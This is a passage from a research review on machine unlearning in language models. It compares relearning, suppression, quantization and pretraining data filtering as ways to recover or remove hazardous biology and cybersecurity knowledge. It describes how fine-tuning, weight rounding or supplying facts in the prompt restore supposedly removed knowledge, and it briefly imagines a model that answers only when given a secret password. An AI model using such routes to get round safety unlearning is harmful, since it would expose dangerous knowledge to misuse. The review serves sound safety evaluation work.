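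Deeb and Roger at first reported the opposite. An early version of their dataset accidentally gave some names two different birthdays, and with that version the facts came back. A reviewer's question led them to the mistake, and the result changed once every name was unique.

They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make those changes easier to reverse. Random birthdays might instead be easy to remove because each one is unrelated to anything else the model knows. The results for years of events fit that explanation less well, since the exact date of an event is also fairly isolated, yet those facts returned. Mixing invented facts into pretraining would be a direct test, but these experiments didn't do that.

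The result adds to the doubts about TOFU, which also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, but one dataset of birthdays is weak evidence for a general rule about fine-tuning. Facts taught this way aren't always easy to remove. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) took models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training toward "I don't know" and found that they quickly regained the facts when trained on TOFU's forget set again. The retrained reference model was more resistant to relearning than any of them.

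### Why look at the weights at all?

Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removal, since a model could be safe enough if its knowledge were merely very hard to reach. But they argue that nobody can reliably measure how hard it is to reach. A developer can test a few jailbreaks, but an attacker may find another, so such tests tend to overestimate safety. If the information is absent from the weights, later attacks can't extract it.

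One could object that even a model that had truly lost the knowledge would fail the test. Suppose someone could remove exactly what a model knows about Harry Potter. The model's remaining knowledge might imply enough about what was removed that a little training could restore it. This should not much reassure a developer worried about misuse, since an attacker could do the same training. And if that training recovers facts that the attacker never supplied, then by the definition above the information is still in the weights.

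A more serious worry is that the test is too lenient. It works if the facts are suppressed as a group, but a method might suppress each fact separately, in a different part of the network. Training on some facts would then not recover the others, and the test would wrongly count them as removed. A model would also pass if no further training could change it and it answered only when given a secret password.

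Deeb and Roger tried to make their test miss knowledge that was still in a model. They taught the model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. They also had the model keep other birthdays of the same kind, so it couldn't just hide all birthdays. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. The test brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%. It also recovered knowledge from a model that its designers had treated to resist fine-tuning. These checks are useful, but a method designed specifically to beat the test would be a harder one.

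RMU seems to hide knowledge by field rather than by fact. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's loss to its weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed it by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% for general text. The first two figures are within each other's margin of error. If RMU barely distinguishes dangerous virology from harmless virology, it probably isn't hiding individual facts, and the held-out test is well suited to it.

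The test has a bigger gap in its coverage of skills. A skill such as writing a program can't easily be divided into hundreds of independent items, so Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions from WMDP. Their result therefore covers a model's knowledge of cybersecurity better than its practical ability.

### Neurons that cancel an answer

Training a model on a few of the facts it unlearned can also restore the others, which suggests that unlearning changes something the facts have in common. Later studies disagree about what they have in common.

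Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppression in individual neurons. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to 0, or it could leave it alone and make another neuron subtract 4. The output is the same in both cases. But if later training weakens the second neuron so that it subtracts only 1, the right answer regains 3 of the 4 points.

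To tell these cases apart, they estimated each neuron's influence on the answer as

$$A = h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ the probability of the answer. They then compared how much positive influence had disappeared with how much negative influence had appeared. In Llama-3.2 3B, most methods had added more negative influence than they had removed positive influence. The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes only small changes.

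They also checked, at each layer, whether the activations favored the right answer or a random wrong one. A model without the fact would be right half the time. After gradient difference, some of the later layers were right only about 20% of the time. To be wrong that consistently, the model must still be able to tell which answer is right.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the same point theoretically. A model's earlier layers determine how much information about an answer its hidden activations contain, and the part that turns those activations into words determines how much of it the output reveals. An unlearning method can therefore make the output uninformative without changing the activations, much as changing a classifier's last layer can stop it from predicting a class.

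Yang and colleagues' recovery figures need to be compared with chance. They trained unlearned models on a small part of a set of celebrity facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from 0% to around 70% for models unlearned with gradient ascent, and to between 53% and 76% for those unlearned with RMU. But each question had three options, and they kept only the questions that the unlearned model got wrong. A model that knew nothing would also start at 0%, and would rise to about a third once training changed its guesses. The 18% and 19% reported for NPO are therefore not evidence of recovery, and neither are most of the results for harmless training on general instructions, which never exceeded 33% on Llama. On Qwen-2.5 3B, though, the same harmless training brought the gradient ascent model to 64%.

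### Suppressed phrasing

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the forgotten facts are linked partly by their wording. They started from a report in *BLUR* that training on text close to the forgotten topic restores more of the forgotten knowledge than training on unrelated text. But the sets of text differed in size, so the models had trained longer on some than on others. When Yoon and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on each set and took the best score reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the characters.

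They then used TOFU to separate the effect of topic from that of wording. After making models forget ten invented authors, they trained some on other questions about those authors and others on questions in the same form as the test but about different people. Finally, they tested whether the models could give the forgotten authors' full names. Training on questions in the same form restored far more names, whether the unlearning method was gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it soon brought names back, while training on questions about the same authors restored none.

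The likely reason is that TOFU's answers repeat the same phrases. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss separately on the repeated phrasing and on the names, and found that it rose much more on the phrasing during unlearning. The model had mostly learned not to begin that kind of sentence, and once training restored the sentence, the name came back too. When they rewrote the forget set in varied wording before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on both. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the names no longer came back.

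This experiment is good evidence that the names were still in the weights, since a model cannot infer an invented name from questions about other people. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi note in *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) that a language model retrained without the invented authors regains nothing in such a test.

TOFU is unusually repetitive compared with research papers, so it is less clear that wording also explains recovery on hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues compared three sets of training text for WMDP, but the sets' similarity in wording to the test questions ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The set closest in topic was also the closest in wording, so the comparison can't separate the effects of topic and wording.

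### The directions that training restores first

Xiao and colleagues look for the shared element in the geometry of the activations. On any collection of text, a model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. The high-variation directions capture what the texts have in common, and the others carry details of particular texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning by gradient ascent mostly changed the high-variation directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change.

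Using a linear approximation of training, they derive how much of the change along direction $k$ is reversed after $n$ steps:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,n = 3$ for a large direction, training reverses 95% of the change. A direction with a hundredth of the variance gets back only 3%.

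CIR and MCU, the two additions in the table above, both steer unlearning away from the large directions. To test the explanation, Xiao and colleagues compared MCU with a version that avoided the same number of random directions. After the attack, accuracy on cybersecurity was 31.6% with MCU and 37.6% with random directions, and accuracy on biosecurity was 26.4% and 29.7%. MCU's accuracy was lower on both, as expected, but the differences are modest, so variance is probably only part of the explanation.

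### Does recovery show that the knowledge had stayed?

A model may relearn a subject quickly because it is good at learning, even if nothing of the subject was left. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because a method can slow relearning without removing anything. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them to stop using some of its rules. The rules took longer to return after longer fine-tuning. The networks took longer to relearn the simplest rules than a new network took to learn them from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression.

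The usual remedy, as with image classifiers, is a comparison model. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German and then switched them abruptly to French. When the researchers reintroduced German, these models learned it faster than models that had switched from English to French. Both groups had already been trained on two languages, so the difference must come from the earlier training on German. Fazel and colleagues show why such a comparison matters when facts can be inferred from one another, using models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. Even a model retrained without the deleted facts partly recovered them by inferring them from the rest of the graph.

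Deeb and Roger's design avoids much of this problem without a comparison model. It tests whether a model recovers held-out facts that it can't learn from the training facts, however quickly it learns those. When the held-out facts are years, general learning ability can't explain their recovery, because other knowledge gives little help in choosing between 1975 and 1978.

It works less well for WMDP. RMU also suppresses harmless biology, which the retrained reference would have kept. Training on the other questions may restore that biology along with some skill at multiple-choice tests, and both would raise the score. Feng and colleagues found that kind of skill on TOFU, in a model that had not been trained on data about the benchmark's fictional authors. If a retrained reference would score 40% on the held-out questions in the earlier example, the original model is 25 points above the reference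 and the recovered model is 17 points above it, so only 68% of the targeted knowledge has returned, instead of 80% or 88%. Nobody knows the reference's actual score, but a model pretrained on filtered data could supply an estimate. *DETER* (2026) describes such filtering as much more durable than unlearning.

Xiao and colleagues' table provides a partial control. If the training questions taught the held-out answers, or a general trick for guessing them, every model should have improved a lot. But the models unlearned with both additions to MLP Breaking reached only 26% to 32% on the held-out questions, even though their MMLU scores (63.8% to 64.7%) were close to the original 65.1%. So most of the 50% to 59% that the weaker methods reached on WMDP probably came from knowledge that was already in the weights. The control is only partial because those additions might also make the model slower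 to pick up useful patterns.

The answer format also affects measured accuracy after retraining, as it did when Feng and colleagues added text to the questions. Their retrained models regained their original biosecurity accuracy when they had to pick a letter. They regained much less when the score depended on the probability they assigned to the text of each answer, especially after unlearning with NPO. Picking the right letter still requires some information about the answer, so the lower scores don't show that the knowledge was removed.

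Most of the held-out-fact results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ataee and Triantafillou examined models up to Qwen3-32B and found that the same method could cause different kinds of internal change in different models. Larger models store more related knowledge, which might make deleted facts easier to infer. It is still unknown how much of any apparent recovery in these models would come from inference rather than memory.

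## Where does the comparison with image classifiers break down?

Researchers who test unlearning on image classifiers know exactly which pictures the classifier has to forget, and the classifier can only output one label from a fixed set. Neither is true when a developer wants to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model. The goal, the size of the model and the way people run it also differ. These differences weaken some of the image findings but not others.

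### When the forget set is only a sample

In the example of the 500 airplanes, the forget set lists every image to be forgotten. The forget text for hazardous biology is only a sample, so a model retrained without it could still learn much of the same material from other documents. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate tasks: unlearning for privacy removes the influence of listed training data, while unlearning for content regulation removes knowledge that could produce forbidden content, whichever data it came from.

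Incomplete lists of the data to remove also occur in image work. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of a training set and gave the unlearning methods only some of the manipulated examples. Suppose the set has 50,000 pictures, 500 of them manipulated, and the developer finds 400. A model retrained without those 400 still trains on the other 100. The researchers found that even when 80% of the manipulated examples were known, retraining without them did not undo the harm. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that ordinary retraining is no longer the gold standard when the list is incomplete.

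SSD removed a backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned examples, though it also made the model considerably less accurate. SSD failed completely on the interclass confusion test, and no method succeeded on both tests. A small sample may be enough to find a backdoor because the poisoned examples share one simple trigger, but hazardous biology has no such single feature.

The comparison breaks down most for the finding about baselines. Fine-tuning on the retain set did well for classifiers because it imitates retraining on data that excludes the forget set. If a language model's retain set still contains hazardous material, even a perfect imitation of that retraining leaves the knowledge in the model.

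Finding the rest of the data may not solve the problem, because there may be no correct list of what to remove. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image generator that should forget Spider-Man. Removing only the copyrighted pictures leaves photos of people dressed as Spider-Man for Halloween, while also removing comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue loses far more than Spider-Man. Someone has to choose which data to remove before a reference model can be retrained without it, so the reference depends on that choice.

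### What a model can infer or be told

Sometimes even the reference model, retrained without the forbidden data, can produce the forbidden content. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. These included personal photos of Mickey Mouse from places like Disney World but no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, yet the model can still generate a recognizable Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem with language models. A model retrained without one person's records might still infer that person's state of health if a user supplies an address and some demographic details and the model has learned about similar people.

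Shumailov and colleagues explain the problem with a toy set of animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who wants the model to know nothing about tigers can delete the definition of a tiger, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can then put the definition back in the prompt. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the unlearned one and $x$ a question about tigers, then

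$$M'(\text{definition} + x) \approx M(x).$$

"UnUnlearning: Unlearning Is Not Sufficient for Content Regulation in Advanced Generative AI" uses the term "ununlearning" for reintroducing removed knowledge through the prompt. This works even after exact unlearning, because a language model that has never encountered tigers still knows what cats and stripes are, so a user can describe a tiger to it. An ordinary image classifier doesn't have this weakness, since its only input is a picture, so a user can't explain a new class to it.

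In the image work, unlearning succeeds if the model matches the retrained reference. If Shumailov and colleagues are right, a capable language model could match its reference perfectly and still do what the developer wanted to prevent. They conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. Filters are limited too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Shumailov and colleagues don't measure how well models use knowledge that a user has put back, but models reason much better now than in 2024, which strengthens their argument.

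One reply is that a user who supplies the missing knowledge must already have it, so unlearning at least prevents the model from being the source. This benefit is real but limited. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone may have found instructions elsewhere and need the model only to explain a difficult part, or to supply one detail that looks innocent by itself. They see unlearning as one tool among several and suggest that regulators ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

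*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a LessWrong post, proposes a much stricter standard. Under it, an unlearned model should do badly at new tasks in the forbidden field even when the test is open-book, though finding or restating what the supplied text implies would probably be acceptable. A retrained reference model that reasons well could fail this test. To pass it, a developer might have to weaken the model's reasoning about the subject as well as remove its knowledge.

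### Passing for privacy, failing for safety

Privacy requires that nobody can tell whether a model was trained on a particular item, whereas safety requires that the model lack an ability. Results in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) show that a model can meet either requirement without the other. The experiments used the MUSE benchmark, with the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and material from a fan wiki as the retain set. The question scores below measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 100. The privacy score compares how well a membership attack works on each model and on the retrained reference. It is zero when the two match, and strongly negative when the attack can still identify the novels as training data.

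| Model | Questions about the novels | Privacy score | Questions about retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient difference | 2.9 | −56.5 | 44.2 |

The reference model passes the privacy test by definition, because it was never trained on the novels. Yet it still scores about half as high as the original model on questions about them, probably because the fan wiki covers the same events. If the novels contained hazardous knowledge, that score would be a safety failure. The gradient difference model has the opposite problem. It answers almost none of the questions, but the attack detects the novels almost as easily as before unlearning.

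Privacy rules sometimes require only suppression, not deletion. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which the European Union's Court of Justice had Google hide certain search results without necessarily deleting the underlying data. But if someone objects only that a company used their data without consent, deleting the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about them.

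A post by scasper called unlearning under-researched. In the comments, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea hoped that the NeurIPS competition, in which classifiers had to forget photos of faces, would help. Another commenter, aog, doubted it because the field concentrated on removing the effect of individual training examples. If hazardous knowledge came from identifiable examples, aog argued, a developer could leave them out of the training data. The harder problem is removing knowledge that a model puts together from many innocuous sources, such as textbooks on biology and computer science.

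Cirstea agreed but thought that removing the identifiable part could still help if it forced the model to work out the rest in explicit reasoning that someone could monitor. scasper also agreed with aog, but considered the competition worth following because its problem was closely related. Neither proposal helps once a model's weights are public, because leaving data out works only for models that nobody has trained yet, and a developer can't monitor the reasoning of a model that runs on someone else's computer. In another comment, Thomas Kwa pointed out that some abilities, such as GPT-4's skill at programming, can't be reduced to a list of facts, though removing them still seemed possible.

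Membership inference provided some of the clearest evidence that classifiers had not forgotten, but it is poor evidence of whether a language model still has hazardous knowledge. It may detect that a model was trained on a virology paper when the model can't use anything in it, or find no trace of the paper when the model has learned the same facts from other sources.

### Forgetting one kind of fish

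Hazardous knowledge is mixed up with knowledge the model should keep, as RMU's damage to harmless virology showed. Most class-removal experiments on classifiers avoid this problem, because they report only average accuracy on the retained classes. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, built a closer counterpart to the language-model problem from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They trained a classifier to name only the group, then had it unlearn aquarium fish, one of the five classes in the group "fish". Afterward, the classifier should no longer label aquarium fish as fish, but it should still label the other four kinds correctly. The table shows accuracy on unseen pictures.

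| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | The other 95 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE made the classifier forget nearly all fish. Average accuracy on the 99 retained classes fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%, so it doesn't reflect most of the damage.

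The new method has two stages. It first raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on the 95 unrelated classes at its original level, and it ignores the other fish. The second stage repairs the other fish. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on them. An ordinary training step along $-g$ would also teach the model to recognize aquarium fish again, so the method takes the step

$$-\eta\,(g - \text{Proj}_V\, g),$$

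where $\eta$ is the step size and $V$ contains the directions that change the loss on aquarium fish or on the unrelated classes. If the step is small, those two losses hardly change while the loss on the other fish falls.

An unchanged average can still hide large changes to single pictures. Suppose two pictures of aquarium fish each have a loss of 5. If one loss falls to 0.1 and the other rises to 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model now recognizes the first fish. When Cheng and colleagues saw this happen, they added a penalty. They sort the $N$ losses from before the repair into $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the current ones into $b_1, \dots, b_N$, and penalize

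$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2,$$

which is about 24 in the example. Without the penalty, the model still recognized 14.3% of aquarium fish, but it also got 87.0% of the other fish right, nearly nine points more than with it. So even this method gives up some accuracy on the other fish in order to forget aquarium fish.

The conflict was worse on photos of faces, where the people to be forgotten differed from others in the same class only in features such as age and glasses. After unlearning, the model still classified 25% of the forgotten group correctly, and its accuracy on the rest of the class fell from 90% to 75%.

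Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, which is closer to the safety goal than to the privacy goal. A reference model retrained without aquarium fish would still have learned from four other kinds of fish, and might well recognize many aquarium fish as fish. Fine-tuning's 62% accuracy could therefore be closer to the retrained model's accuracy than the new method's 2% is. Whether fine-tuning is a strong baseline here depends on the developer's goal.

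The experiment only partly matches the problem of removing hazardous knowledge, because a fact in chemistry can belong on both sides of the boundary. In the experiment, every picture has a label that puts it on one side, and this determines exactly what the second stage should repair. Bogen and colleagues note that a high school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing the whole course would go too far.

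Some dangerous subjects may be easier to separate. Another commenter on scasper's post, Gabe M, suggested that knowledge of bioweapons might be a small cluster, distinct from the rest of expert biology. scasper proposed measuring such separation by unlearning one textbook at a time and scoring the model on an exam for every subject. A good method would lower only the score on the exam that matches the unlearned textbook.

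### Rounding the weights

People often run language models with quantized weights, meaning weights rounded to fewer bits. With $N$ bits, a simple version replaces each weight $w$ by

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest weight is 8 and unlearning changes another weight from 3.0 to 2.8. With four bits, the rounding step $\Delta$ is 1, so both values round to 3 and the change disappears. With eight bits, $\Delta$ is 0.0625, and the new weight rounds to 2.8125, so most of the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the recovery of forgotten knowledge in the same way. If enough weights round to the same values as they did before unlearning, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original.

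Zhang, Wang and colleagues found on MUSE that models unlearned with methods that also protect retained knowledge kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. Rounding to eight bits made little difference. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the original text, measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

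| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| KL minimization | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Rounding the weights adds no text from the novels, and it didn't improve the reference, so the recovered passages must already have been in the weights. The evidence is strong for KL minimization and NPO but weak for gradient difference, which ended only about four points above the reference. On questions about the novels, gradient difference rose from 2.9 to 33.7, but the reference scored 24.1 at four bits, so retraining would also have left much of the knowledge behind that rise.

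Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested facts about famous people that a model had learned in pretraining. The question score rose from 27.6 to 49.3 for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, but only from 36.1 to 42.7 for the one unlearned with NPO. The original model scored 76.4. They did not test hazardous knowledge.

They blame the small steps that unlearning takes to avoid damaging the model. MUSE uses a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a thirtieth of the peak rate used to train Llama 3 8B. When they took larger steps but updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, KL minimization scored 16.6 on the passages before rounding and 16.4 after. The same change made gradient difference worse in other ways, reducing its score on a trivia test from 6.7 to zero.

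Methods from 2026 resist rounding better. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports 4-bit models that stay close to their full-precision versions. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding lowered the score by 5 points on questions about the novels but raised it by 9 on news articles. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) tests the explanation more directly by counting how many edited weights still differ from the original after rounding. These results don't show that the methods remove the knowledge, because a change that survives rounding may only suppress it.

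Rounding the weights didn't restore forgotten material in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, perhaps because those models were smaller than the language models. The experiments also used different unlearning methods and a different kind of forget set, so the contrast may not be due to images versus text. *RAZOR* (2026) tested unlearning on CLIP, a larger model that links pictures with text. Scores got worse when the weights were rounded to eight bits and worse still at four, most of all for methods that had updated the whole model. Those scores measure both forgetting and usefulness, so the decline doesn't prove that forgotten material returned.

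The classifiers' resistance to rounding is therefore no reason to expect a language model to resist it too. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that unlearning is easier to reverse when the weights have barely changed, which fits the language-model results well.

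## Do newer methods remove hazardous knowledge rather than hide it?

Unlearning that barely changes the weights is easy to reverse, so newer methods either change the weights much more or prevent the model from learning the material in the first place. Developers can leave hazardous text out of training, or confine what the model learns from it to weights that they later delete. If the model already exists, they can apply unlearning and then train a fresh network to copy the model's behavior, or they can train the model to resist further training. The evidence of real removal is strongest for leaving the text out and weakest for training the model to resist further training.

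### Leaving the text out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. One model saw all the text. For the others, a filter first took out documents related to hazardous biology:

1. A language model lists the key terms in the 24,453 papers of WMDP's biology forget set.
2. The filter keeps every document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92% of the main training data.
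3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those that seem to be about the hazardous topics.

The stricter version skips the classifier and discards everything the term list flags, which is 8% to 9% of documents. The milder version uses the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it discards 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

A model trained on filtered data is the closest thing so far to a retrained reference for hazardous knowledge, with the unfiltered model as the original. The match is inexact because the filter, which determines the forget set, misses some hazardous passages and discards some ordinary biology. Researchers can still use the pair to compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on most of the hazardous material.

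To find out, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breakers, one of the more durable unlearning methods, to the unfiltered model. They also revised the test, because a model can get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right by always picking the longest answer. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

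Before any attack, filtering and circuit breakers looked about equally good. The filtered models scored at chance when they judged each answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored somewhat higher than the models with circuit breakers. If the filtered models are a fair reference, circuit breakers pushed scores too low.

A modest amount of further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the circuit breakers but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The Wikipedia text contained little or nothing that could answer the questions, and the filtered models' unchanged scores show that it didn't teach test-taking skill either. So the knowledge that the circuit-breaker models regained must have been in their weights all along. Earlier relearning experiments on WMDP had no filtered models as a control. When O'Brien and colleagues trained on the hazardous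 papers themselves, the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the other defenses.

They don't consider that a lot in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get, because WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

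A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as expected from Shumailov and colleagues' argument about ununlearning. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

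The side effects are less clear than the headline result suggests. Scores on subjects outside biology didn't fall, but the measure of harmless biology left out virology, where RMU did the most damage, because it overlaps too much with WMDP. The models were also fairly weak and had no chat training.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false facts, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of training, hoping to confuse the model. The filtered models' WMDP scores often went up instead. They suspect that the false papers drew the model's attention to biology and so helped it guess. A rise in a WMDP score after training on biology is therefore weak evidence that the model has regained any true facts.

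### What developers have done with filtering

Anthropic ran a similar comparison in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to score each training document for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed documents that scored above a threshold, and trained pairs of models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Filtering lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, and scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly.

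They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to chance, because the margin over 25% shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Two thirds of the margin remained. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge. If a model either has the answer or guesses, filtering reduced the share of answers it had from about 12% to about 8%.

The result also shows how hard it is to choose a filter. The classifier that scored best on artificial test documents made results slightly worse when Chen and colleagues added it to the pipeline, perhaps because real training documents look different. They left tests of resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so all their evidence comes from model outputs.

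OpenAI also reports removing harmful content from the training data for its 2025 open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (model card, quoted in Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues point out that no developer that mentions such filtering explains precisely what it removed or how it checked the effect. In a later LessWrong post, O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, although attackers can still fine-tune a filtered model or put the missing facts in the prompt.

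### Knowledge in weights that can be deleted

The model learns from any hazardous documents the filter misses, but a filter that catches nearly all of them also discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* that finds 98% of the hazardous documents has a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

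Gradient routing is meant to tolerate such mistakes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set aside part of a network before training and let text on the unwanted topic change only that part. After training, they delete it. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
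|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | all | removable ones only |
| Labeled as wanted | all but the removable ones | all but the removable ones |
| Unlabeled | all | all |

The last row shows why the method can do better than filtering. An unlabeled document about viruses may change any weight, but by then the removable weights already predict such text well. If they reduce the error on that document by 90%, the other weights have correspondingly less to learn from it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

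Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabeled data leaks into the rest of the network, using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabeled tokens. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even 64 million is tiny for a language model.

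The first attempt at hazardous biology was less convincing. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 virology-related tokens in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the removable part raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so it damaged the whole model. After brief repair on general text and brief retraining on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on general text, a selective but small effect. In a smaller test on stories, where the researchers labeled everything, data filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did no better than RMU once they corrected for general damage.

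Selective masking did better on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens, and tried to remove biology, 3.7% of the total. They compared masking with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles, and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It cost about 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training. They then retrained each model until it was as good at biology as one that had seen everything:

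| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 92 million |

The original training data had about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered and masked models needed roughly two thirds of that to catch up, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth. By the definition used here, masking counts as removal and RMU clearly does not.

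The main doubt is that masking leaves the model slightly worse at everything, which could itself slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues started retraining from weakly filtered models with equally poor general performance, the difference between the two methods disappeared in the later stages. Masking is therefore probably only as durable as weak filtering. The models were also too small to give meaningful WMDP scores, so all of these results measure loss on text.

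### One model with several switches

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea so that one model can serve different users. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. A developer can delete the virology modules for the public and keep them for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering needs a new run for each.

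They report results as a compute ratio:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{training steps an ordinary model needs to reach this loss}}{\text{training steps in the ordinary model's full run}}.$$

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. It doesn't mean the model kept 60% of its virology knowledge, because much of that text is predictable from ordinary English alone. For example, a model trained on children's stories that included none about deadlines still scored 0.65 on deadline stories, and GRAM scored 0.61 with its deadline module deleted.

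Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters on web text, code and papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and with both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as models grew. They did only one run at each of the larger sizes.

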